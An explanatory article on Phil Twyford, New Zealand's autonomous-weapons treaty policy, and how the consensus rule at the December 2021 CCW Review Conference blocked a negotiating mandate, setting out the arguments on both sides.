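# Phil Twyford, New Zealand and the failed push for autonomous weapons negotiations at the Sixth CCW Review Conference, December 2021

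## The weapons convention, its consensus rule and negotiating mandates

Phil Twyford was New Zealand's Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their Sixth Review Conference in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. Two weeks earlier he had announced that New Zealand would seek a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The conference had to decide whether to open negotiations on these weapons. Several major military states objected, and because CCW meetings decide by consensus, the conference agreed only that a group of experts would hold ten more days of talks in 2022.

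The New Zealand Gazette's *Appointment of Ministers* (2020) dates Twyford's appointment as disarmament minister from 6 November 2020, and he held the post until 1 February 2023. New Zealand created the post in June 1987, when parliament passed the act that made the country a nuclear-free zone. The act also made the minister chair of a public advisory committee on disarmament. In 2020 the foreign ministry believed that no other country had a separate disarmament portfolio. The post lapsed between 2011 and 2018, and the government that took office after the 2023 election appointed nobody to it.

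### A framework treaty with protocols

A United Nations conference adopted the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. It had 125 parties in 2021 and 128 by May 2026, according to its entry in the UN treaty register.

The convention's main text sets out where the rules apply, how states join and how they can add to what they have agreed. All limits on particular weapons are in separate protocols. Three protocols date from 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003, according to *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, a guide by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. States accept each protocol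 separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supplies a model declaration that existing parties can use to consent to a protocol they have not yet joined.

Creating a new protocol takes several steps. The parties first discuss a weapon, usually in an expert group open to all of them. If they want to go further, they adopt a mandate, an agreed instruction on what the group may do and for how long. To draft legal text, the group needs a negotiating mandate, not just one to discuss or consider options. Delegations then work out a text, a conference adopts it, and each government decides through its domestic procedures whether to be bound.

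In a briefing paper published before the December conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) cited blinding lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons because states had adopted a dedicated ban before the lasers came into use, despite disagreeing about whether existing law already prohibited them.

Review Conferences, held about every five years, review the Convention and set its future work. Annual meetings of the parties deal with business in between. The United Nations' *Final report of the Preparatory Committee* (2021) reproduces the provisional agenda for December 2021, which included an item on proposals for additional protocols, so the conference could consider a protocol on autonomous weapons as part of its ordinary business. Under the timetable, one of two main committees would take up the item, and the conference would adopt its final document on the last afternoon.

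### What consensus requires

A new protocol to the Convention needs consensus because Article 8 provides that additional protocols shall be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and the states at the 1980 conference adopted the Convention by consensus. The rules of procedure that the parties used for the 2006 and 2011 Review Conferences did not contain the word "consensus". Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) provides only that the conference shall take decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention".

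Tim Caughley, a senior fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, traced this chain on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) and found a gap in it. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980. They let the Convention be adopted without a vote because there was little disagreement over its terms, but they did not accept that this settled how later meetings would make decisions. On Caughley's reading, the parties need consensus to adopt a protocol, but nothing in the text clearly requires it for lesser decisions, such as which of two competing drafts to work from. A mandate to begin negotiations would seem to be one of those lesser decisions, since it creates no law.

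In practice, however, delegations treat consensus as the rule for decisions of every kind. The parties wrote it into the December 2021 mandate for the expert group on autonomous weapons, which requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The procedure is also hard to change from inside. The 2006 text allowed the conference to amend or suspend its own rules, but only by a decision of the conference, which a state that insists on consensus for all decisions can block.

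Consensus requires less than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two UN disarmament officials, defines it as the absence of a formal objection and counts a request for a vote as an objection. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent or put its reservations on the record without blocking it. In some forums, states have even dissociated themselves from parts of an outcome without stopping its adoption.

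To block a decision, a state only has to object and decline to withdraw its objection. Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will and a critic of the Russian position, wrote in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* that on the last day of the 2021 conference the Russian delegation kept repeating that its position had not changed, and that passage after passage was removed from the document.

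Any single party can block a decision, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) points out, so the consensus rule matters well before there is a treaty text to accept or reject. Negotiations need a mandate, which also requires consensus. One objector can therefore prevent the others from drafting a treaty, even though it would not have to join that treaty.

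The number of states that speak up is also a poor guide to the number opposed. Ebo and Prizeman write that governments in the Conference on Disarmament, a different Geneva body with the same rule, can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. The same could happen under the Convention, where a state with doubts about a mandate gains nothing by voicing them once another state has objected. In the same paper, they credit consensus with keeping militarily significant states in the Convention's talks, including some that see no need for new rules, but say it slows progress.

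### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is one example. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory, then dives into the source. The operators choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of attack. Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would cover every system in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the object to be attacked.

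Governments had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons by 2021, partly because they disagreed about the word "lethal" in the expert group's official title. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, an account of the year's talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun reports that a small group including India, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word. Most delegations wanted to drop it, some because a weapon that does not kill can still break international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The word matters for weapons such as the Harpy, which was designed to destroy radars, though there may well be people next to them.

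States also disagreed over how to treat different degrees of autonomy. France and Germany proposed to distinguish fully autonomous systems from partially autonomous ones, and the expert group's chair in 2021, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, took up the idea. States would prohibit the former as unlawful in themselves and regulate the latter. Several delegations doubted that lawyers could draw a usable line on a scale of autonomy, and opinion in the group shifted towards regulating how a weapon is used.

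Many delegations thought that the group needed a common understanding of these characteristics before it could make progress. Chile answered that the question could wait until treaty negotiations began. The dispute was partly about procedure, because requiring an agreed definition before negotiations gives every party in a consensus body another way to block them.

### From informal meetings to an expiring mandate

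The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal by establishing an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, as set out in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). "Open-ended" means that any party may take part. In practice the experts are government delegations, and the ICRC and campaign groups also attend.

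The group started work in 2017 with a mandate to explore and agree on possible recommendations. In 2019 the parties widened the mandate slightly, so that the group could also consider, clarify and possibly develop aspects of the "normative and operational framework", roughly the rules and practices that govern such weapons. According to Bruun, the group disagreed from the start about whether existing international law was clear enough or states needed new rules, and whether any new rules should be legally binding.

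The main product of these years was a set of 11 guiding principles, which states agreed in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States also recognised that some interaction between human and machine is necessary to comply with the law, but they left open the hardest question, which was what kind and how much. A state could therefore endorse all 11 principles and still hold either that existing law was sufficient or that a treaty was necessary.

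The pandemic then disrupted more than a year of meetings. In 2021 the group made up some of the lost time by meeting for 20 days in Geneva, more than in any earlier year. Reaching Critical Will's *2021 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists sessions in August, in late September and from 2 to 8 December. The group's mandate expired at the end of that year. Its last session ended five days before the Review Conference opened, without a recommendation on what should come next, so the conference had to decide that itself.

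Without a new decision by the deadline, the group would have had no instruction to continue. States content with existing law could accept that outcome. The consensus rule also allowed supporters of a treaty to block a weak mandate, but doing so risked ending talks that included the United States, Russia, China and India.

### Three kinds of mandate

The least ambitious option was to renew the 2019 mandate, a step diplomats call a "roll-over". Russia was the most prominent supporter of this option. The group would have continued to consider and clarify the existing framework, and it could have recommended non-binding products that Russia was willing to support, such as a manual or a compendium of the relevant law. It could also have recommended a treaty, but only if every party agreed, and the parties would then have needed to make a further decision before negotiations could start.

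Pecsteen made a broader proposal, under which the conference would gather the points of agreement into a political declaration (a joint statement without legal force) and give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Under the draft report of its December session, the group would "negotiate an instrument" in 2022, according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Because an instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code of conduct, delegations could have begun writing a text under such a mandate without first settling its legal status. Pecsteen openly urged them to accept some "constructive ambiguity". The United States, which was promoting a code of conduct, was among those worried that the word "instrument" already favoured a treaty.

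To remove that ambiguity, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the African Group and a cross-regional group of eleven states, including the Philippines, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. In a statement recorded for the conference, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, ICRC president Maurer (2021) also called for a decision to start negotiating binding rules. He wanted the rules to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people, and to strictly regulate the rest. This two-tier approach had gained support during 2021, but delegations still disagreed about which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. An explicit mandate would have let them debate this over draft articles.

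A negotiating mandate would not have committed any party to the result. The parties would still have had to adopt the finished protocol by consensus, so any of them could have blocked it, and a government that let the text through could then have declined to join.

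## Twyford's case for a treaty and New Zealand's position

New Zealand had taken part in the expert talks before it had a formal policy on autonomous weapons. A Cabinet committee approved the policy on 16 November 2021, and Twyford announced it on 30 November, two days before the expert group began its last session. He argued for a treaty in strong moral language, but the policy itself was more cautious, and his critics at home focused on what ministers had left out of it.

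### Twyford's arguments

Twyford's main objection was to letting machines decide to take a human life. *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, quotes him on 30 November calling that prospect "abhorrent". Evidence that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier does not answer this objection, because the weapon would still be choosing whom to kill. A better reply is that the person who launches the weapon has already made the decision that matters, though how convincing this is depends on how much that person knew about what the weapon would attack.

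In the same statement, which the website Inside Government published in full, Twyford accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet seem to be in use on the battlefield. He wanted rules in place before they were. However, UN investigators had reported in March 2021 that an autonomous drone attacked fighters in Libya, though they left open whether a person was controlling it.

Twyford also thought that these weapons could make war more likely. Satariano, Cumming-Bruce and Gladstone (2021) quoted him in the New York Times on 17 December, the last day of the conference, as saying that killer robots, once mass-produced, could "lower the threshold for war" because they would remove people from the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The reasoning is that governments hesitate to go to war partly because they fear losing soldiers, and would hesitate less if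 machines did the fighting. Remotely piloted drones already keep their crews out of danger, so the argument requires autonomy to add something more. Twyford's reference to mass production suggests that this might be greater numbers, since a state could launch far more autonomous weapons than it has people to operate. This is a prediction, and the article gave no example of a war that had started in this way.

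Twyford also argued that a new arms race was under way. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst whom Satariano and colleagues interviewed, agreed and did not expect anyone to call it off soon. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, told them that military leaders fear falling behind because countries cannot easily see what others are building. This uncertainty is a reason to want common rules but also to doubt them, because governments cannot easily check whether their rivals are complying.

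Twyford supported a treaty despite the resistance of the major military powers. He argued that great powers had to be dragged into earlier disarmament treaties, and in the November announcement he recalled that New Zealand had successfully pressed for binding rules before.

In a lecture in May 2021, Twyford said that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but in reality had to compromise, although there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed", according to a student magazine report (Currie (2021), in *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*). Six months later, ministers had to decide where that line was.

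### What ministers agreed

The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee made the decision with Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern in the chair and Twyford present. According to its minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), ministers regarded autonomy as a spectrum, from existing systems they considered acceptable to future weapons designed to operate completely outside human control. They noted that the risks generally rose with the level of autonomy.

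The committee agreed that New Zealand would advocate a legally binding instrument. It would seek an express prohibition on autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements", and controls on all others to keep enough human oversight throughout the life of the system. This was a version of the two-tier approach gaining support in Geneva. Ministers also backed efforts to strengthen weapons reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

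The minute does not specify how predictable or controllable a weapon has to be, so much would have depended on the negotiations. Whether the radar-seeking Harpy passed the test, for example, might depend on how well its operators knew the area. The phrase "legal or ethical requirements" also made it possible to argue that some weapons were unacceptable on moral grounds even if they complied with existing law.

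Ministers noted that some autonomous weapons offered potential military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. They wanted new rules for these weapons partly "to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". Armed forces may be more willing to adopt a weapon once the law is clear about how they can use it. Twyford said in his announcement that the policy would also preserve interoperability, the ability of New Zealand's forces to work with those of its defence partners. A treaty that banned weapons those partners relied on could have made joint operations difficult.

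The committee also agreed to support interim steps that would not be legally binding, such as guidelines, declarations and norms, and said these should be "without prejudice" to binding measures later.

The ministers had agreed to seek a ban on some lethal autonomous weapons and controls on the rest. Some accounts described a broader policy. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* named New Zealand among the countries that had called for a "total ban" on these weapons.

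### A "forward-leaning mandate"

For the December conference, the committee agreed that New Zealand would play "an active and constructive role in seeking a forward-leaning mandate" for the expert group. The term "forward-leaning mandate" has no fixed meaning in the Convention's procedure. It could describe any mandate more ambitious than the last one, even if it did not require delegates to draft a text, as a negotiating mandate would have.

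An explicit mandate to negotiate a treaty would have met the ministers' aim, and the group chair's proposal for an "instrument" of unspecified legal status probably would have too. Only a plain renewal of the 2019 mandate clearly fell short. Even the compromise text of 16 December, under which the group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", could count as a small step forward, though Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, reported that most of the delegations that spoke about it expressed deep regret.

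The loose wording gave the delegation room to compromise. Under the consensus rule, New Zealand could not obtain a negotiating mandate unless the states that opposed one agreed. If ministers had told their diplomats to accept nothing less, the delegation might have had to either ignore its instructions or block the only mandate on offer. The minute does not record whether this was the reason for the wording.

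Campaigners at home understood the policy as a stronger commitment. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, welcomed what it took to be a promise to push for negotiations "as a matter of urgency". It also asked the government to prepare a proposal for a negotiating mandate with other concerned states and put it to the December meetings. The conference documents listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, include four working papers, from the ICRC, China, the Holy See and Russia. New Zealand did not submit one, though it may have supported a proposal orally or in informal consultations.

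### The joint paper with six other states

New Zealand had set out more of its position earlier in 2021, in a paper with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico. The same seven states had sponsored an earlier joint submission with Belgium and Germany, according to *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). By 2021, a Belgian ambassador was chairing the expert group and Germany was submitting proposals with France.

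Bruun cites the seven-state paper for the argument that complying with international humanitarian law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. For example, an attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On this view, a machine can only supply information for that judgement. The seven states wanted the group to include the point in its recommendations. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement.

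This is a legal counterpart to Twyford's moral objection, and it supports a treaty more strongly. Governments may disagree with him about what is abhorrent, but every party accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. If that law already reserves certain judgements for people, a treaty would spell out an existing duty. The weakness is that the law's text does not state this rule explicitly, so the seven states had to infer it from the kind of judgement the law requires.

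The paper's other argument, that a responsible human chain of command and control must remain in place, was less controversial. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States made the same point in a joint paper. All but Japan are New Zealand's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. New Zealand had chosen to write with a different group, and it disagreed with at least three of these partners about the need for a treaty. Bruun lists Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that warned against regulating too early.

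The seven-state paper's title describes it as a set of "possible consensus recommendations". Brazil, Chile and Mexico also submitted a separate paper whose title mentioned a "legally binding instrument", and they explicitly asked for a mandate to negotiate one. Bruun includes New Zealand among the supporters of a binding instrument but not among her examples of delegations that asked for a negotiating mandate. Her examples are not a complete list, so New Zealand may have asked as well.

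On 4 August, Ireland presented the seven states' views on the human role in using force, and New Zealand spoke for itself on the subject the next day. New Zealand also submitted its own paper for the September session. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2021) records it taking the floor eight times between 2 and 8 December.

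### New Zealand at the Review Conference

New Zealand made its main statement on the afternoon of 13 December, during the general exchange of views. According to Acheson (2021), in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, New Zealand argued that states had created the Convention as a dynamic treaty that could respond to changes in security, in weapons and in what the public considers reasonable for civilians and combatants to endure. It also argued that the Convention could not be a forum that starts discussions on the most pressing issues but cannot conclude them.

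This was a criticism of how the Convention was working, and it implied that the expert talks should lead to a result. At least in Acheson's summary, it did not explicitly request negotiations. The call in the same article to negotiate a binding instrument is Acheson's own.

It is unclear whether Twyford gave New Zealand's speech. The recording log in the UN Office at Geneva's *6th Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2021) shows New Zealand speaking at 15:18 for just over four and a half minutes. The log identifies speakers only by country, and it marks the entry "VIDEO", as it does those of Russia, Croatia, Peru and Montenegro but not those of most other delegations that afternoon. In Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, the speaker is an unnamed man. Both records are consistent with a video address by Twyford or by a male official. The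 New York Times article quoted Twyford without saying where he had spoken, although it reported that the president of the ICRC "told the Geneva conference" of his concerns.

On 14 December, New Zealand spoke in both main committees, one of which dealt with the expert group's future mandate. On the last day, in a joint statement delivered by Switzerland, New Zealand and 15 other states expressed frustration with the process and urged states to use their veto "responsibly and seldom".

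These records establish that New Zealand wanted a treaty and was dissatisfied with a process that could not produce one. None of them shows New Zealand explicitly asking for a negotiating mandate, but they are mostly lists and summaries, and it could have made the request in one of its committee speeches or in private.

### Critics who wanted more

The Cabinet text is quite firm on the treaty itself, since ministers agreed that New Zealand "will advocate for a legally-binding instrument". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch considered New Zealand's endorsement weakly worded, a description that better fits the instruction for the conference. Twyford was more direct in public than the committee had been. He said New Zealand would push for new international law and use the Geneva talks to make the case for "a convention or treaty".

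The domestic campaign's coordinator, Edwina Hughes, praised the effort to secure agreement across government and the technology industry. But the campaign had a more specific objection, that the policy did not include a ban on weapons that target people, which it called "absolutely essential". For example, a drone might reliably recognise enemy uniforms, attack only people wearing them and return when its operator recalls it. Such a drone might well count as predictable and controllable, in which case New Zealand's policy would have allowed it under certain controls. The campaign would have prohibited it because software would still be selecting a human being to kill.

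That drone is hard to accept under Twyford's own moral argument. If it is abhorrent to delegate the decision to kill, making the machine more predictable does not remove the problem. Human Rights Watch reported before the conference that a group of ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted to ban both unpredictable weapons and those that target people, as the ICRC did. New Zealand had adopted only the first ban. However, limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects was contentious, and France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether it was legally workable. Twyford had already said in May that opposition in principle would have to give way to compromise, which is a partial answer to the campaign. The policy's reference to ethical requirements also left New Zealand free to support a wider ban later.

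The campaign was also worried about interim measures, because it expected states that saw military advantage in autonomous weapons to encourage voluntary guidelines to delay a treaty. The concern had some basis, since the United States was promoting a code of conduct. New Zealand's government required, as a safeguard, that interim steps not prejudice binding rules. This condition protects the country's legal position, but it cannot stop other governments from treating a voluntary code as sufficient. But refusing all interim steps would have left New Zealand with nothing to support whenever one state blocked a treaty. The foreign ministry still takes this approach, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes voluntary initiatives as interim measures on the way to binding rules.

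Campaigners also wanted New Zealand to pass its own law. In December 2020, they had launched a petition asking parliament to prohibit the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons in the country, and to urge the government to support treaty negotiations. They argued that even successful negotiations would take years, while parliament could act at once without other countries' consent. New Zealand had legislated on its own before, with its 1987 nuclear-free law. A national ban would have kept New Zealanders from taking part in developing or using these weapons, though it would not have restrained any other country.

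Twyford's announcement dealt only with international rules. At his lecture in May, the magazine's reporter had asked how he would work towards disarmament in New Zealand, a question about the armed forces in general rather than autonomous weapons. "My role is purely international," Twyford replied, adding that the military was an important part of the country's place in the world. Richard Jackson, who directed the University of Otago's peace studies centre, was disappointed that the government would not discuss alternatives to its existing military model.

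Parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee reported on the petition in late 2022. According to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the committee agreed that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work, but did not fully support the request for domestic action. The campaign criticised the committee for not addressing the gaps in the 2021 policy, particularly the lack of a ban on targeting people. It also complained that one passage of the report seemed to confuse autonomous search-and-rescue systems with weapons. The petition's supporters included the appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, which Twyford chaired as minister.

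## The opposing states' case and how the mandate was blocked

The states that resisted a negotiating mandate held different positions. Russia saw no need for any new rules, while the United States was willing to write voluntary ones. Others mainly thought it was too early to regulate. The opposing states disagreed with treaty supporters mainly over whether existing humanitarian law was enough.

### Russia's defence of existing law

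Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a working paper dated 27 September, opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. Russia argued that humanitarian law covers every weapon and "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for autonomous ones. An attacker must spare civilians whether a person or a sensor picks the target. Such general rules also cover weapons not yet invented, whereas a treaty written around the technology of 2021 could soon be out of date.

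Russia also argued that autonomy could protect civilians by reducing harm from an operator's mistakes or mental and physical state. If so, singling out highly autonomous weapons for restriction would make little sense. More surprisingly, Russia included the operator's "ethical, religious or moral values" among the human factors that cause harm. Such values can lead a soldier to hate the enemy, but also to refuse an unlawful order.

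Russia committed itself to maintaining human control but wanted each state to choose the method, and it dismissed "meaningful human control" as a concept with little relevance to the law. It accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration of use and area of operation could make it more predictable and so help it comply with the law. Supporters of regulation also wanted limits of this kind, so much of their dispute with Russia was about whether an international rule should make them compulsory.

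Russia wanted states to agree on a common understanding of autonomous weapons before the group went further. It sought a definition that would allow for future technology and satisfy scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Russia also called the Convention the "optimal forum" and said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In December, Palestine complained that many states that called the Convention the only appropriate forum also refused to negotiate there (Acheson, 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*).

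### The American code of conduct

The United States agreed that existing law was sufficient, but put more weight on the benefits of autonomy. Bruun reports that it told the expert group autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards, because they were accurate and gave protection in combat. For example, a munition that can recognise a tank may need fewer shots to destroy it, and no soldier has to stay nearby to guide it. On this view, a broad ban would give up such gains to prevent misuse that the law already forbids.

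On 2 December, the US official Josh Dorosin rejected a binding instrument and proposed "a non-binding code of conduct" instead, as quoted in Space War's *US proposes code of conduct at UN for killer robots*. A code would probably be faster to negotiate and easier to revise than a treaty, and it might include governments that would never ratify one. But a state that ignored the code would break no legal obligation. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported after the conference that the American proposal for states to spend two years considering a code won little support.

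In 2022, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom described the voluntary approach more fully in a joint paper (United Nations, 2022). They offered principles and good practices for every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

In its September paper, Russia called even talks to negotiate "rules of conduct" premature. This does not support the Arms Control Association's description of Russia as another advocate of a code of conduct.

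### Other states that resisted a treaty

India was among the most prominent states claiming that existing law was sufficient. It also objected to international standards for weapons reviews, which it considered a national matter. The United Kingdom, Israel and Australia were more open to new commitments. According to Bruun, they thought it would be enough to clarify existing law and add positive obligations. Positive obligations are duties to do something, such as test a weapon or train its operators, rather than bans.

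Japan, South Korea, Turkey and France also warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early. But France supported some limits, and had proposed with Germany that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

Portugal proposed a compendium of the existing law that applied to these weapons. It said this would not rule out a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as a way forward, according to Human Rights Watch. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done the work, and the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction". Some delegations also feared that it would suggest existing law was adequate.

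### China's support for a ban on use

China does not fit easily on either side. Bruun lists it among the states that recommended a legally binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries calling for new law, but with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use alone would let states develop, manufacture and stockpile the weapons, so much of the arms race would continue, and a government with a stockpile could quickly abandon the ban in a war.

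China's definition made the ban even narrower. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, China had described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, among other things, operate without human control throughout their task and cannot be stopped once started. A drone that chose its own human targets but that its operator could recall would fall outside that description. In 2021, China also took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate, so its support for a ban did not amount to support for the treaty New Zealand wanted.

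### Whether commanders could answer for these weapons

If existing law is enough, it should make someone responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks civilians. Russia said responsibility lies with the official who assigns the weapon its task and orders its use. The United States (2020) had told the expert group that a clear chain of command and a system of military law and discipline would help ensure accountability.

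These answers work well in some cases. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it often mistakes civilians for fighters, the decision to launch could be unlawful, and the commander could not blame the machine. Responsibility is harder to assign if the weapon passed its tests, the commander used it as instructed, and it still attacked an ambulance for reasons nobody foresaw. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might find nobody guilty. Human Rights Watch saw this as an accountability gap, and added that victims would face legal and practical obstacles in suing the programmer or manufacturer.

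According to the United Nations, the expert group recognised in 2022 that states remain responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. A government may therefore owe reparations even if no individual has committed a crime. Conventional weapons also malfunction without anyone being guilty, so this gap in individual responsibility is not entirely new. But it could become much larger if commanders routinely let systems whose behaviour they could not predict choose targets.

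Human control does not guarantee accountability either. Acheson noted that in the week of the conference the US military decided to hold nobody responsible for a drone strike in Afghanistan that had killed ten civilians. She took this as a warning about what would happen with autonomous weapons. The decision also shows that a treaty on autonomy would not fix the reluctance of armed forces to punish their own members. But a treaty could forbid commanders to launch weapons they cannot predict or control, which would make the hardest accountability cases rarer.

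### Whether greater precision would be enough

Precision is valuable, but a missile that hits exactly the person its software selected may still hit a civilian. Humanitarian law also protects fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, so an attacker may have to interpret someone's behaviour as well as recognise a uniform or weapon. The balance between civilian harm and military gain can also change from minute to minute.

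Human Rights Watch argued that machines would struggle with these judgements, partly because nobody could program them in advance for every situation. That argument is less convincing for systems that learn from examples than for those that follow fixed rules, and it could weaken further as the technology improves. It is also weak where the judgement is simple, as when a ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile far from any civilians. The American argument is strongest in such cases. However, these are reasons to oppose a total ban, and many supporters of a treaty wanted to regulate such systems rather than prohibit them.

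A weapon could be accurate on average and still misidentify members of one group more often than others. New Zealand pointed out that algorithms had already led to bias in civilian life. Russia and the United States thought it premature to include the risk of bias in the expert group's recommendations, though they were open to discussing it later.

Greater precision would not resolve Twyford's moral objection either. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, holds that human dignity depends on how the decision is made and who makes it, as well as on the outcome.

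### How far Twyford's arguments meet the opposing case

Twyford's moral argument is therefore a fairly strong reply to the United States. But it does not refute American claims about accuracy, and someone who cares most about limiting civilian deaths could decide that greater accuracy outweighs his discomfort.

His argument that autonomous weapons would make war more likely, which Pakistan also made in the expert group, directly addresses the American claim that these weapons protect soldiers. Both claims may be true, since a weapon that saves soldiers in one war can also make a government more willing to start another.

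This argument also shows a limit of the Russian position. Humanitarian law governs how states fight and does much less to regulate arms races or decisions to go to war, so even perfectly clear rules on using autonomous weapons would not address those dangers. The UN Charter does restrict the use of force, but it predates these weapons, and Twyford's concern was that they would weaken governments' practical reasons for restraint.

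Twyford's moral objection is a weaker reply to Russia, because finding a weapon abhorrent may be a reason to change the law but does not prove that the law is unclear. New Zealand and six other states handled this better in their joint paper on ethics by separating whether a weapon can be used lawfully from whether states should use it at all. Russia, however, maintained that principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" could not be the sole basis for banning a weapon, and that public attitudes might change with experience. The parties had no agreed way to decide how much public conscience should count.

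### The chair's draft and the December session

The formal talks in 2021 started late. According to *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (Acheson, 2021), Russia refused to allow meetings that were not fully in person, so delegations could hold only informal online consultations in June and July. But the group then had 20 days of formal meetings, so lack of time alone does not explain why it failed.

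Pecsteen, the group's chair, circulated his draft report on 22 November. The session opened on 2 December, and after two days the text still included his proposals for a political declaration and a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised drafts from 6 and 7 December and a final draft from 8 December.

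Delegations disagreed about the declaration as well as the mandate. India, Turkey and the United States wanted it to stay close to language that everyone had already accepted, such as the 2019 guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that merely repeating those principles would ignore the progress since then. Bruun's account, which draws largely on recordings of the meetings, links several states to particular objections during the year, though her lists are not exhaustive:

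| Proposed text | States that objected | Objection or result |
|---|---|---|
| "Human control" as the required standard | Canada, Israel, United States | The group did not adopt the term |
| Risk of algorithmic bias | Russia, United States | Premature to include |
| Guidance on weapons reviews | India | Too prescriptive |
| Political declaration as drafted | India, Russia, Turkey, United States | Premature and too far-reaching |
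| "Instrument" in the new mandate | United States | Could favour a treaty in advance |
| A mandate broader than that of 2019 | Russia, India | Preferred a simple renewal |

On 8 December, the group cut the substance from its report, leaving only a few paragraphs. One recorded that delegations had discussed how to reflect their deliberations and had not reached consensus. Pecsteen's material for the declaration became a chair's summary, which did not carry the authority of an agreed text. The Arms Control Association wrote that Russia and other opponents had blocked the group from submitting a report, but the group did submit this much-reduced one, which made no recommendation on a mandate.

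### The closed consultations and the final wording

At the Review Conference, delegations worked out a compromise mandate in closed informal consultations, and the chair of the second main committee presented it on the afternoon of 16 December. The public record does not show who demanded each change, but the result was close to what the opponents had asked for. The text no longer contained the words "negotiate" and "instrument", and the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

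Treaty supporters did get a few useful phrases in the mandate. The group was to take into account "the example of existing protocols", which gave supporters grounds to propose a new one, and to let ethical perspectives as well as international law guide its work. But the mandate also covered "other options", and in 2022 delegations used it to discuss everything from a treaty to the view that no further legal measures were needed. The mandate required consensus both to elaborate measures and to adopt the group's report.

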